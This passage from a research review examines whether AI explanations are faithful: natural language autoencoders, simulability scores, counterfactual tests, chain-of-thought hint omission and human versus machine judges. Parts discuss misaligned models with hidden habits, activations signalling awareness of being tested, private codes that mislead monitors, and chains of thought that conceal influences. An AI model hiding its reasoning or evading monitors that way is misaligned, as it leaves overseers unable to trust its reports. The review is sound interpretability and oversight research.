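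This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have come from what it had learned about reward models in its own training instead of from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its starting weights implicitly contained this knowledge. The information would be useful to an auditor either way, but the result is weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations.

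### False statements

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In the couplet example, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. They therefore recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

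These checks cover only claims about the text. A statement such as "the model is planning to deceive the user" can't be checked against the transcript, and Anthropic acknowledges that such statements could contain the same kind of error. Šekrst and Geld point out that the tool is therefore hardest to verify where it would be most valuable. A researcher can confirm a planned rhyme by intervening, but there is no independent record of a production model's hidden goals.

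### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. In their example, a description lists the kind of words that set off the activation, such as "unfortunately", and then gives its supposed purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the stated purpose would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one, as long as the reconstruction stayed similar.

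In the rabbit experiment, changing the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld argue that this evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score, and they propose making such interventions routine. If editing a claim in the description doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model's behavior matches the edited claim.

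An early result pointed to this gap between identifying an activation and describing it. Chalnev independently developed a method much like the NLA. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that its descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good". A description that only summarized the source passage could identify the right activation, since few of the other 999 would come from similar text.

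Denamganaï then tested the two abilities separately, on a released NLA for the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the test measured which came closest to the real activation. The NLA's own description came closest in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed. The 95% interval for that second result, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes chance.

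In one of these copies, the user's question was about copyright instead of trademark compliance. Such edits increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and descriptions of other conversations increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstruction therefore lost more accuracy when the wording changed but the meaning didn't than when a false claim was introduced in nearly the same words.

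Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. Since NLA descriptions contain many false claims, some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, and no method could rank those pairs correctly. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can recognize a true claim. The comparison also used one NLA and 35 conversations, and tested only claims about the text.

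Denamganaï describes a different experiment that avoids this assumption. Researchers trained one NLA from an ordinary warm start and another from a warm start with deliberately implausible descriptions. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. This tenfold difference in plausibility hardly affected the reconstruction, and both rates are far too low for anyone to rely on the descriptions.

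### Private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code, like the explainers that leak a label through their choice of punctuation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from a fill-in-the-blank template, so Dingeto knew exactly which claims were true.

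Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of the original description, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and $r(z_{\neg c})$ is the score after changing claim $c$. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim is "grounded", meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. A grounded claim can still be false. For example, if the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the object in the story is a lamp, the reconstructor can learn that "mirror" means the lamp, but the description would mislead a human reader.

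The NLA developed such codes in all five runs with standard training. For the affected blanks, the rate of grounded claims exceeded the rate of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. A gap of 0.60 could mean that the reconstruction depended on the word in 80% of cases but the word was true in only 20%. To check whether these codes were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. The grounding rate for the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded.

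Nobody has found codes like these in the released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had another language model reword descriptions, and the median effect on the reconstruction was 2.1% of the effect of substituting a description of another conversation. These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording, but they might miss one like the "mirror" example, because a faithful paraphrase or translation would still mention a mirror. Replacing the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, is a better test for that kind of code.

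Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B found that its descriptions gave good reconstructions, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in them were grounded. This is a minimum, because the test missed many claims it should have counted. It detected only 28% of topics known to be present in the activation. Still, the reconstructions seem to depend mainly on the gist of the text. Dingeto also found that much of the specific detail was missing from the activations, which would help explain why the verbalizer often invents it.

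As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the task model so that simple predictors can read chosen facts from its activations. New NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial scenes. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, up from close to zero without this training. As with other methods that change the task model, the resulting explanations describe the new model, not the original.

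### Better reconstructions and less useful descriptions

Further training can improve an NLA's reconstructions while making its descriptions less useful for some tasks. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B. The NLAs improved on every test during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, their reconstructions continued to improve, but they got worse at naming the method the model had used on a mathematics problem and at revealing the historical period of a book. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have dropped useful information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more.

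There is good evidence that NLA descriptions can contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer, and it was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so NLA descriptions would have less to add on these tests if the task model were stronger.

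Bazzani and Mossing also improved the NLAs. Their verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final phase of training, they used a language model to reward claims that were true of the text and penalize false ones, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague claim is less likely to be false.

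The judge couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalized them. The extra training therefore didn't directly teach the verbalizer to be right about what the model is planning or why. It could make those claims more persuasive without making them more accurate, because readers who find the checkable claims correct will be inclined to trust the rest.

### Reconstructing an activation and predicting an output

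An NLA with a perfect score might still not help anyone predict the model's outputs. The FVE weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, but the output may depend mostly on a part that varies little. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, and the model refuses a request whenever the second number is positive. A description that conveys only the first number has an FVE of 0.9 but is useless for predicting refusals, while one that conveys only the second has an FVE of 0.1 and predicts every refusal.

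An activation is also only one point in the computation. Denamganaï notes that information can reach the output through the model's attention to other parts of the text, without passing through the activation that the NLA reads. An activation can also contain information that doesn't show in the output, which is why auditors want to read it. For example, it might encode that the input is probably a test. An explanation that revealed this would not raise the simulability score if the information never changed the model's answers.

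Bazzani and Mossing included one test that is close to counterfactual simulation. Qwen3-8B had answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the model would have answered correctly without the hint. Performance on this test did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and the changes to the NLA did not help either. They also cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

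## Whether predicting a model means understanding how it works

A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from a description that contains false claims. Simulability scores have a similar weakness, because an explanation can be wrong about what causes a model's decisions and still lead people to predict them correctly.

### A wrong explanation that predicts well

Suppose a bank's model decides whether to approve a loan using only the applicant's postcode but, according to its explanation, it approves people with high incomes. High earners mostly live in the approved postcodes, so the two rules give the same decision for 95% of applicants. Anyone who believes the explanation will predict those decisions correctly, even though the model ignores income.

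Now suppose a tester invents applicants whose incomes and postcodes are unrelated. Half of them have high incomes and half live in approved postcodes. The explanation correctly predicts 50% of decisions, no better than tossing a coin. The tester then goes back to the original 1,000 applicants and swaps high and low incomes, but leaves postcodes alone. The model's decisions stay the same, while every prediction from the explanation flips. The explanation is now right only for the 50 people it used to get wrong, which is 5%.

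| Applicants tested | Accuracy of the income rule | Accuracy of the postcode rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Income and postcode unrelated, evenly split | 50% | 100% |
| Originals with income reversed | 5% | 100% |
| Originals with income and postcode both reversed | 95% | 100% |
| Originals with a different loan purpose | 95% | 100% |

The last three rows are all counterfactual tests, but only the one that reverses income by itself exposes the false explanation. The predictions and the decisions both flip when income and postcode change together, and both stay the same when the loan purpose changes.

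This holds for any pair of rival explanations. Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the outputs they predict for input $x$, and let $D$ be the set of inputs in the test. The explanations can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ, so

$$\left|\text{Acc}_D(e_1) - \text{Acc}_D(e_2)\right| \le P_{x \sim D}\left[e_1(x) \neq e_2(x)\right]$$

Among the original applicants, the right-hand side is 5%. Testing more applicants like them would measure the gap more precisely but could not widen it. A simulator's mistakes could easily hide a gap of 5 points. A simulability score therefore applies only to the kind of inputs tested, and counterfactual tests help only if the rival explanations predict different outputs for the edited inputs.

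This conflicts with the aim of using realistic cases. Mayne and colleagues paired real records to avoid implausible edits. In the bank's records, income and postcode usually go together, so most real pairs would support the income rule, just as the original applicants did. Realistic cases are suitable for estimating how well an explanation will predict next month's decisions, but finding out what the model uses requires cases that break the usual pattern, and these may look odd.

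The 5% result also matters to applicants who act on the explanation. A refused applicant might find a better-paid job and reapply from the same address, and the model would refuse them again.

### A factor that barely affects the score

Language models that assess loan applications can have a milder version of this problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, along with hiring and university admissions tasks. They created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's chain of thought cited that attribute as a reason.

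Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their applications listed a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

If religion has a net effect of about 4 decisions in 100, a simulator that used only the applicants' finances could get nearly the same average simulability score as one that also used their religion. But an auditor looking for discrimination would care more about those few decisions than about all the others.

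Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect without examining the model's internal computation. A language model read 30 sample inputs for each task and suggested attributes that might matter, and the program varied them. This method is easy to apply broadly, but it can't detect the influence of an attribute that the language model didn't suggest.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They called this the Model Assumption. If it were true, an explanation that predicted every possible output would also have to describe the model's reasoning correctly. But one program can compute 6 × 7 by repeated addition while another looks it up in a table, and the two can agree on every multiplication. Jacovi and Goldberg made the assumption explicit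 so that researchers could debate it, not to defend it.

Without that assumption, low scores are more informative than high ones. An explanation that clearly implies the wrong output can't be a full and accurate account of how the model decides, but different accounts may all imply the right output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against judging whether an explanation is faithful by how well people perform with it. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

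Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless rejected the idea that an explanation must be either faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Researchers can therefore expect to find a counterexample to any method if they look for one. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Suppose the bank's model used income for large loans and postcode for small ones. The income explanation would then be faithful for large loans, and the bank could rely on it for those.

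They left open how to calculate the degree of faithfulness, and a simulability score isn't a direct substitute. The original income explanation predicts 95% of the decisions, but it isn't 95% faithful, because the model used income in none of them.

An explanation can also be completely faithful but useless for prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which reproduce the model exactly but don't help a person predict it. An explanation that people can use must leave out most of the computation, and it is hard to know which omissions will mislead them.

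### Precision, generality and plausibility

Chen and colleagues studied how well a language model's written explanations predict its answers to related questions. They measured an explanation's precision, which is how often predictions based on it are correct, and its generality, which is the variety of questions it applies to.

To calculate these, a language model reads an explanation and writes related questions. A simulator then judges what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which it implies an answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

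$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\{h(x') = f(x')\}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between questions in } C^*$$

For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation implies that pork belly would also be hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it wouldn't be. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer.

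Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first was answering yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and the second was choosing the better of two replies to an online post. The simulators were crowdworkers for the first task and GPT-4 for the second. Precision was between 77% and 84% on the yes/no questions and between 85% and 93% on the replies. Random guessing would give 50%.

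Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and justifications written after the answer, although a chain of thought might be expected to describe the model's reasoning better because it comes before the answer. They suggested that both may fail to match the model's internal reasoning, but said that this would need further experiments.

Precision is not measured against a baseline, so it counts predictions that the simulators could have made without the explanation. The explanations did make some difference, though. When Chen and colleagues forced the model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

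They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual correctness and logic. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how it was calculated, although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (about 0.38). This is hard to reconcile with Fernandes and colleagues' view that simulability is a good proxy for plausibility. Each precision score came from only about six usable questions, so sampling noise may have hidden a modest correlation. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that training models to write explanations people like will make the models easier to predict.

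### Explanations of longer answers

Nobody can be expected to predict a whole summary word for word, so in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event, its summary of another article should include that article's key event too.

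One study tested GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and on medical advice, with the medical questions taken from a Taiwanese health website. Student annotators checked the points. For news, precision was 0.81 with a chain of thought and 0.89 with an explanation written afterwards. For medical advice, it was only 0.51 and 0.59. In a larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

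Limpijankit and colleagues concluded that models explain skills such as summarizing better than they explain tasks that depend on knowledge. But they instructed the models to keep the news explanations abstract and not to reveal the topic. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so a reader could often have predicted this without an explanation. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.8 came from the explanations.

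The medical scores may understate how faithful the explanations are. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise. A model might advise them to warm up properly and exercise less hard, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. The explanation of the original advice may have been accurate even though it doesn't cover the supplement. The program that split explanations into points was also less reliable on the medical explanations, splitting 57% of them correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

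### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested more directly whether an explanation contains information about a particular model. Their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Averaged across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

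Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalized gains for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
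| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't produce one before answering and still had an advantage.

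The same table shows that another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. As in Hong and Roth's test with swapped chains of thought, most of the useful information was not specific to one model. The explanations could still be accurate, because two models may weigh the risk factors for heart disease similarly enough that either one's explanation roughly fits the other. But a high gain can't show whether they do.

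Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not been trained on the first model's outputs. An explainer trained on thousands of those outputs might do better.

They also describe a normalized gain of 1 as perfectly faithful. In the bank example, a simulator that guesses at random is right half the time, so the false income explanation would have a normalized gain of (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 on the original applicants and −0.9 with the incomes reversed.

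### When all the simulators are wrong

In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model led all five simulators to the wrong prediction, as did 6% to 9% of those from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models.

In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Either avoiding action or sparing women could explain the first choice, but only sparing women explains both. One pair of choices is too little to establish that GPT-5.2 generally spares women, but it shows that the stated principle didn't determine what the model chose.

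When models predicted someone's income, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex and age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant factors, rather than hiding social bias.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the simulators' errors. A simulator that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, while simulators given the model's explanations reached 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

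### The case for prediction

People usually want an explanation of a model to predict what it will do. A doctor needs to know which patients a diagnostic tool will get wrong, and an auditor needs to know whom a loan model will refuse. An explanation that reliably answers these questions is useful even if the model doesn't work the way the explanation describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this view fairly, although it argues against relying on it. In its example, a model makes a correct diagnosis by copying from similar past cases but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the textbook reasons to check the diagnosis.

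Anyone can also check a prediction by observing the model's next output, but there is no written record of a large model's true reasoning to compare with its explanation. This is why Hase and Potts could use a simulator's success as a training signal for faithfulness.

The bank example doesn't refute this position either. Reversing the applicants' incomes exposed the false explanation, and that was itself a test of prediction. If two explanations of a model differ in a way that will ever affect a decision, they must predict different outputs for some input. On this view, the way to fix a misleading score is to choose better inputs.

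### The case for knowing the cause

That remedy works only if the tester knows which inputs to try. Suppose the bank expands to a city where many high earners live outside the approved postcodes. The income explanation will start to fail there, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Someone who knew the postcode rule could have predicted every decision in the new city without testing the model there.

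Barez and colleagues therefore set stricter conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include all the relevant causes. Barez and colleagues don't require a record of every internal calculation, and they accept that an incomplete account can sometimes give enough insight for a particular task.

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. For example, earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model added 36 and 59. It combined stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other features for addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description predicts the right answer to every sum, so no test on sums the model gets right could reveal that it is false.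 An engineer who relied on it to fix the model's mistakes might look for a faulty carrying step that the model doesn't have.

Barez and colleagues also cite tests of how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint in the prompt that the model followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Yet Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret models. Among the 42 medical papers, 16 did.

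Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They repeated the hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced these chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings. The text had therefore influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

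Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it. They take this as a sign that single samples are often incomplete because they compress the reasoning. But extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares beside the suggested answer. Also, someone who reads only one explanation doesn't benefit from a better one the model might have written.

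The distinction still affects what an auditor should do. The financial reasons Claude Sonnet 4 gave may have actually influenced its loan decisions. If so, the auditor can keep them and add religion. Adding postcode can't repair the bank's income explanation, because an applicant who read the longer version would still believe earning more could help.

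## Whether machine scores carry over to people

Applicants, doctors and auditors need explanations of models, but most of the training methods described so far take their reward from a machine. Malladi and Srivastava tested OPeX's explanations on people. Volunteers ranked Scaffold-Maximizing Training's saliency maps but never had to predict anything. A higher machine score might be evidence that people will predict the model better, but only tests with people can establish that.

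### Tests with people

Hase and Bansal's 32 students took 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classifier labelled excerpts from film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The tests covered five explanation methods: LIME; Anchor, which looks for a condition that is usually enough to fix the output; a method that shows a path of edits leading to a different output; Prototype, which shows the most similar known example; and a combination of the other four.

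Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on records. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on records (95% margin of error 8.8) but by only 1.0 on reviews. Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation (margin 8.6) and had no clear effect in forward simulation. No other effect was statistically significant, including that of combining all four methods. Even these two gains are slightly uncertain, because Hase and Bansal grouped the same data in two ways, which gave 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would be significant even if every explanation were useless.

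In one failure, the classifier had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced that word with "teary", so Anchor's condition no longer held and the explanation gave no basis for predicting the classifier's output. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

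Some students also struggled to remember what they had learned from the explained examples by the time they had to make predictions. A language model with the examples in its prompt doesn't have this problem, so the same explanations could help it much more than they help a person.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would get the answer right. On reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. LIME had the highest average rating on reviews but barely helped students there. Hase and Bansal noted that they had not shown there was no association, but the ratings are a poor substitute for testing the students.

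Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger online experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied saliency maps of image classifiers and predicted the classifiers' labels for new images. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that untrained people can't easily tell apart. In the third, participants tried to understand a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The maps helped in the first two tasks, some methods much more than others, but not in the third. Standard automatic scores for faithfulness did not predict well which maps would help people.

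Both studies found that a method can help people on one task but not on another. A machine score would have to reflect these differences to be a good guide to whether a method helps people.

### People and model judges on the same explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the closest comparison between people and machines. It used yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GPT-4 answered each question and explained its answer, either with a chain of thought or with a justification written afterwards. The task was to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question.

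The 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. They made predictions first without the explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which is a normalized gain of about 5%. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The explanations therefore made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, but that a persuasive detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, "so police officers will be judged dangerous".

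Two language models also acted as judges. Averaged across three models' explanations, accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers' much smaller ones, because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no every time.

For example, when GPT-4 had written both the justification and the follow-up question, the judge, GPT-4.1, attempted 74.5% of the questions without explanations and 91.0% with them. Its accuracy over all questions rose by 18.5 points, from 62.2% to 80.7%. If it had guessed at random on the questions it declined and got half of them right, its accuracy would have risen by only about 10 points, from about 75% to 85%. The rest of the gain came from the judge attempting more questions.

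The table applies the same correction to each type of follow-up question. Language models wrote the questions for three types, and the other four types come from controlled edits, such as adding a relevant fact or replacing "all" with "some". The comparison is approximate because GPT-4.1's figures are for GPT-4's chains of thought, whereas the volunteers saw both kinds of explanation and a smaller set of questions. Accuracies are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

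| Follow-up question | People without | People with | People's gain | GPT-4.1's gain | GPT-4.1's gain with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 | 20.5 | 10.1 |
| From GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | 1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| From Llama-3.3 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36 | 40 | 4 | 18.6 | 6.5 |
| Adds context | 76 | 82 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Replaces a key term | 76 | 80 | 4 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
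| Changes a quantity | 82 | 84 | 2 | 23.4 | 10.0 |

The correction lowers GPT-4.1's average gain from 15.9 points to 7.3, still more than three times the volunteers' gain. A judge that had to choose would probably do better than chance on some of the questions it declined, so the true gap might be smaller or larger.

Explanations help both people and judges on average, but on different types of question. They helped people most on questions with added context, where they helped GPT-4.1 least because it was already right on 82% of those questions without them. On questions written by language models, explanations helped GPT-4.1 considerably and people not at all. Each human figure is based on 100 predictions, so the order of the human gains is very uncertain, but nothing here suggests that the judge's gains could substitute for human gains.

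Hong and Roth also report how often the volunteers and a judge gave the same prediction, which was 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures match the breakdown for the weaker judge. For the stronger one, the breakdown averages about 57% in both conditions. This is not much agreement for yes/no questions. Two observers who are right 61% and 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on

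$$0.61 \times 0.75 + 0.39 \times 0.25 \approx 0.56$$

of the cases. Agreement with the weaker judge was highest, at 82%, for questions with added context, which people found easy. It fell to 30% for questions that reverse an assumption.

### The case for machine simulators

There are strong practical reasons to use machine students instead of people. Pruthi and colleagues pointed out that Hase and Bansal's participants learned from very few examples, and blamed this for the lack of significant differences between most methods. A machine student can learn from thousands of examples. People also have their own ideas about the task, which may stop them from predicting a model that makes unusual mistakes. They are also too slow and expensive for most training loops.

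Some evidence also suggests that machine and human scores agree. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* describes SimEvals, a method that trains a machine-learning model on the same information that a participant in a planned study would see. The paper covers three tasks: forward simulation, judging whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting errors in a model's training data. It compares the results with earlier user studies, including Hase and Bansal's, and with a new one. Where the SimEvals model scored significantly higher with one explanation than with another, people did too.

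SimEvals is meant to help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. The paper warns against treating the machine's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, because the machine doesn't share people's cognitive biases, and it advises ignoring small differences. This is a sensible use. If a trained machine can't find anything useful in an explanation, people probably won't either, so researchers can skip testing it on them. But a machine may succeed by using patterns that no person would notice, so a high score only justifies testing the explanation on people.

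Other work relies more heavily on the correlation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases in fact-checking and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator is a model of the same design as the task model, and pairs of phrases help it most. Sun uses its scores to approximate how useful the explanations are to people, citing an "established positive correlation" between simulability and human evaluations of usefulness. In that passage, Sun gives no figure for the correlation and cites Pruthi and colleagues for the use of a machine in place of people.

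Pruthi and colleagues' study is a weak basis for assuming that Sun's ranking holds for people. Their check with crowdworkers found no significant difference between explanation types, and they called human studies a "valuable complement" to automatic ones. Their student models also predicted new cases without explanations, while Sun's simulator receives explanations during the test, so even a good correlation between people and those models might not carry over to that set-up. Sun's ranking may still be right, since the phrases may well help people too, but the score alone can't establish that.

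### What a validation study would need

A study of whether machine scores carry over to people should give people and machines the same explanations and test cases. The baseline should also be the same for both, so if people see the original input and output without an explanation, the machine should too. The answer options have to match as well, including any option to decline to answer.

The study should then compare how much each explanation improves people's predictions with how much it improves the simulator's, because a person and a simulator that ignores the explanation can agree just by knowing the task. For choosing or training explainers, the important question is whether the explanations that help the simulator most also help people most.

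This takes a lot of data, because human gains are often small. Suppose one group predicts with explanations and another without, and accuracy is around 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{\delta^2}$$

predictions. For a gain of 10 points this is about 380, but for Hong and Roth's gain of 2 points it is about 9,400. Predictions by the same person tend to resemble each other, which pushes the number up, though having each person predict both with and without explanations can bring it down.

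Too little data can also hide a real connection. If $R_{\text{people}}$ and $R_{\text{machine}}$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of gains, meaning how closely each would match a repeat of the same measurement, then the expected correlation is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{people}}\, R_{\text{machine}}}$$

If machine and human scores have a true correlation of 0.8, but their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 respectively, the study would measure a correlation of only 0.48. A low correlation between machine scores and a small human study is therefore weak evidence against the machine scores. Researchers also need reliable human scores before they can claim a high correlation.

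The researchers would also have to specify which machine's scores they were validating. In Hong and Roth's later comparison, scores from a judge and a trained student conflicted on explanations made from templates, so they could not both match people's. The study should include explainers trained to raise the machine's score, since such training can change what a high score means.

### Predicting a model and working with it

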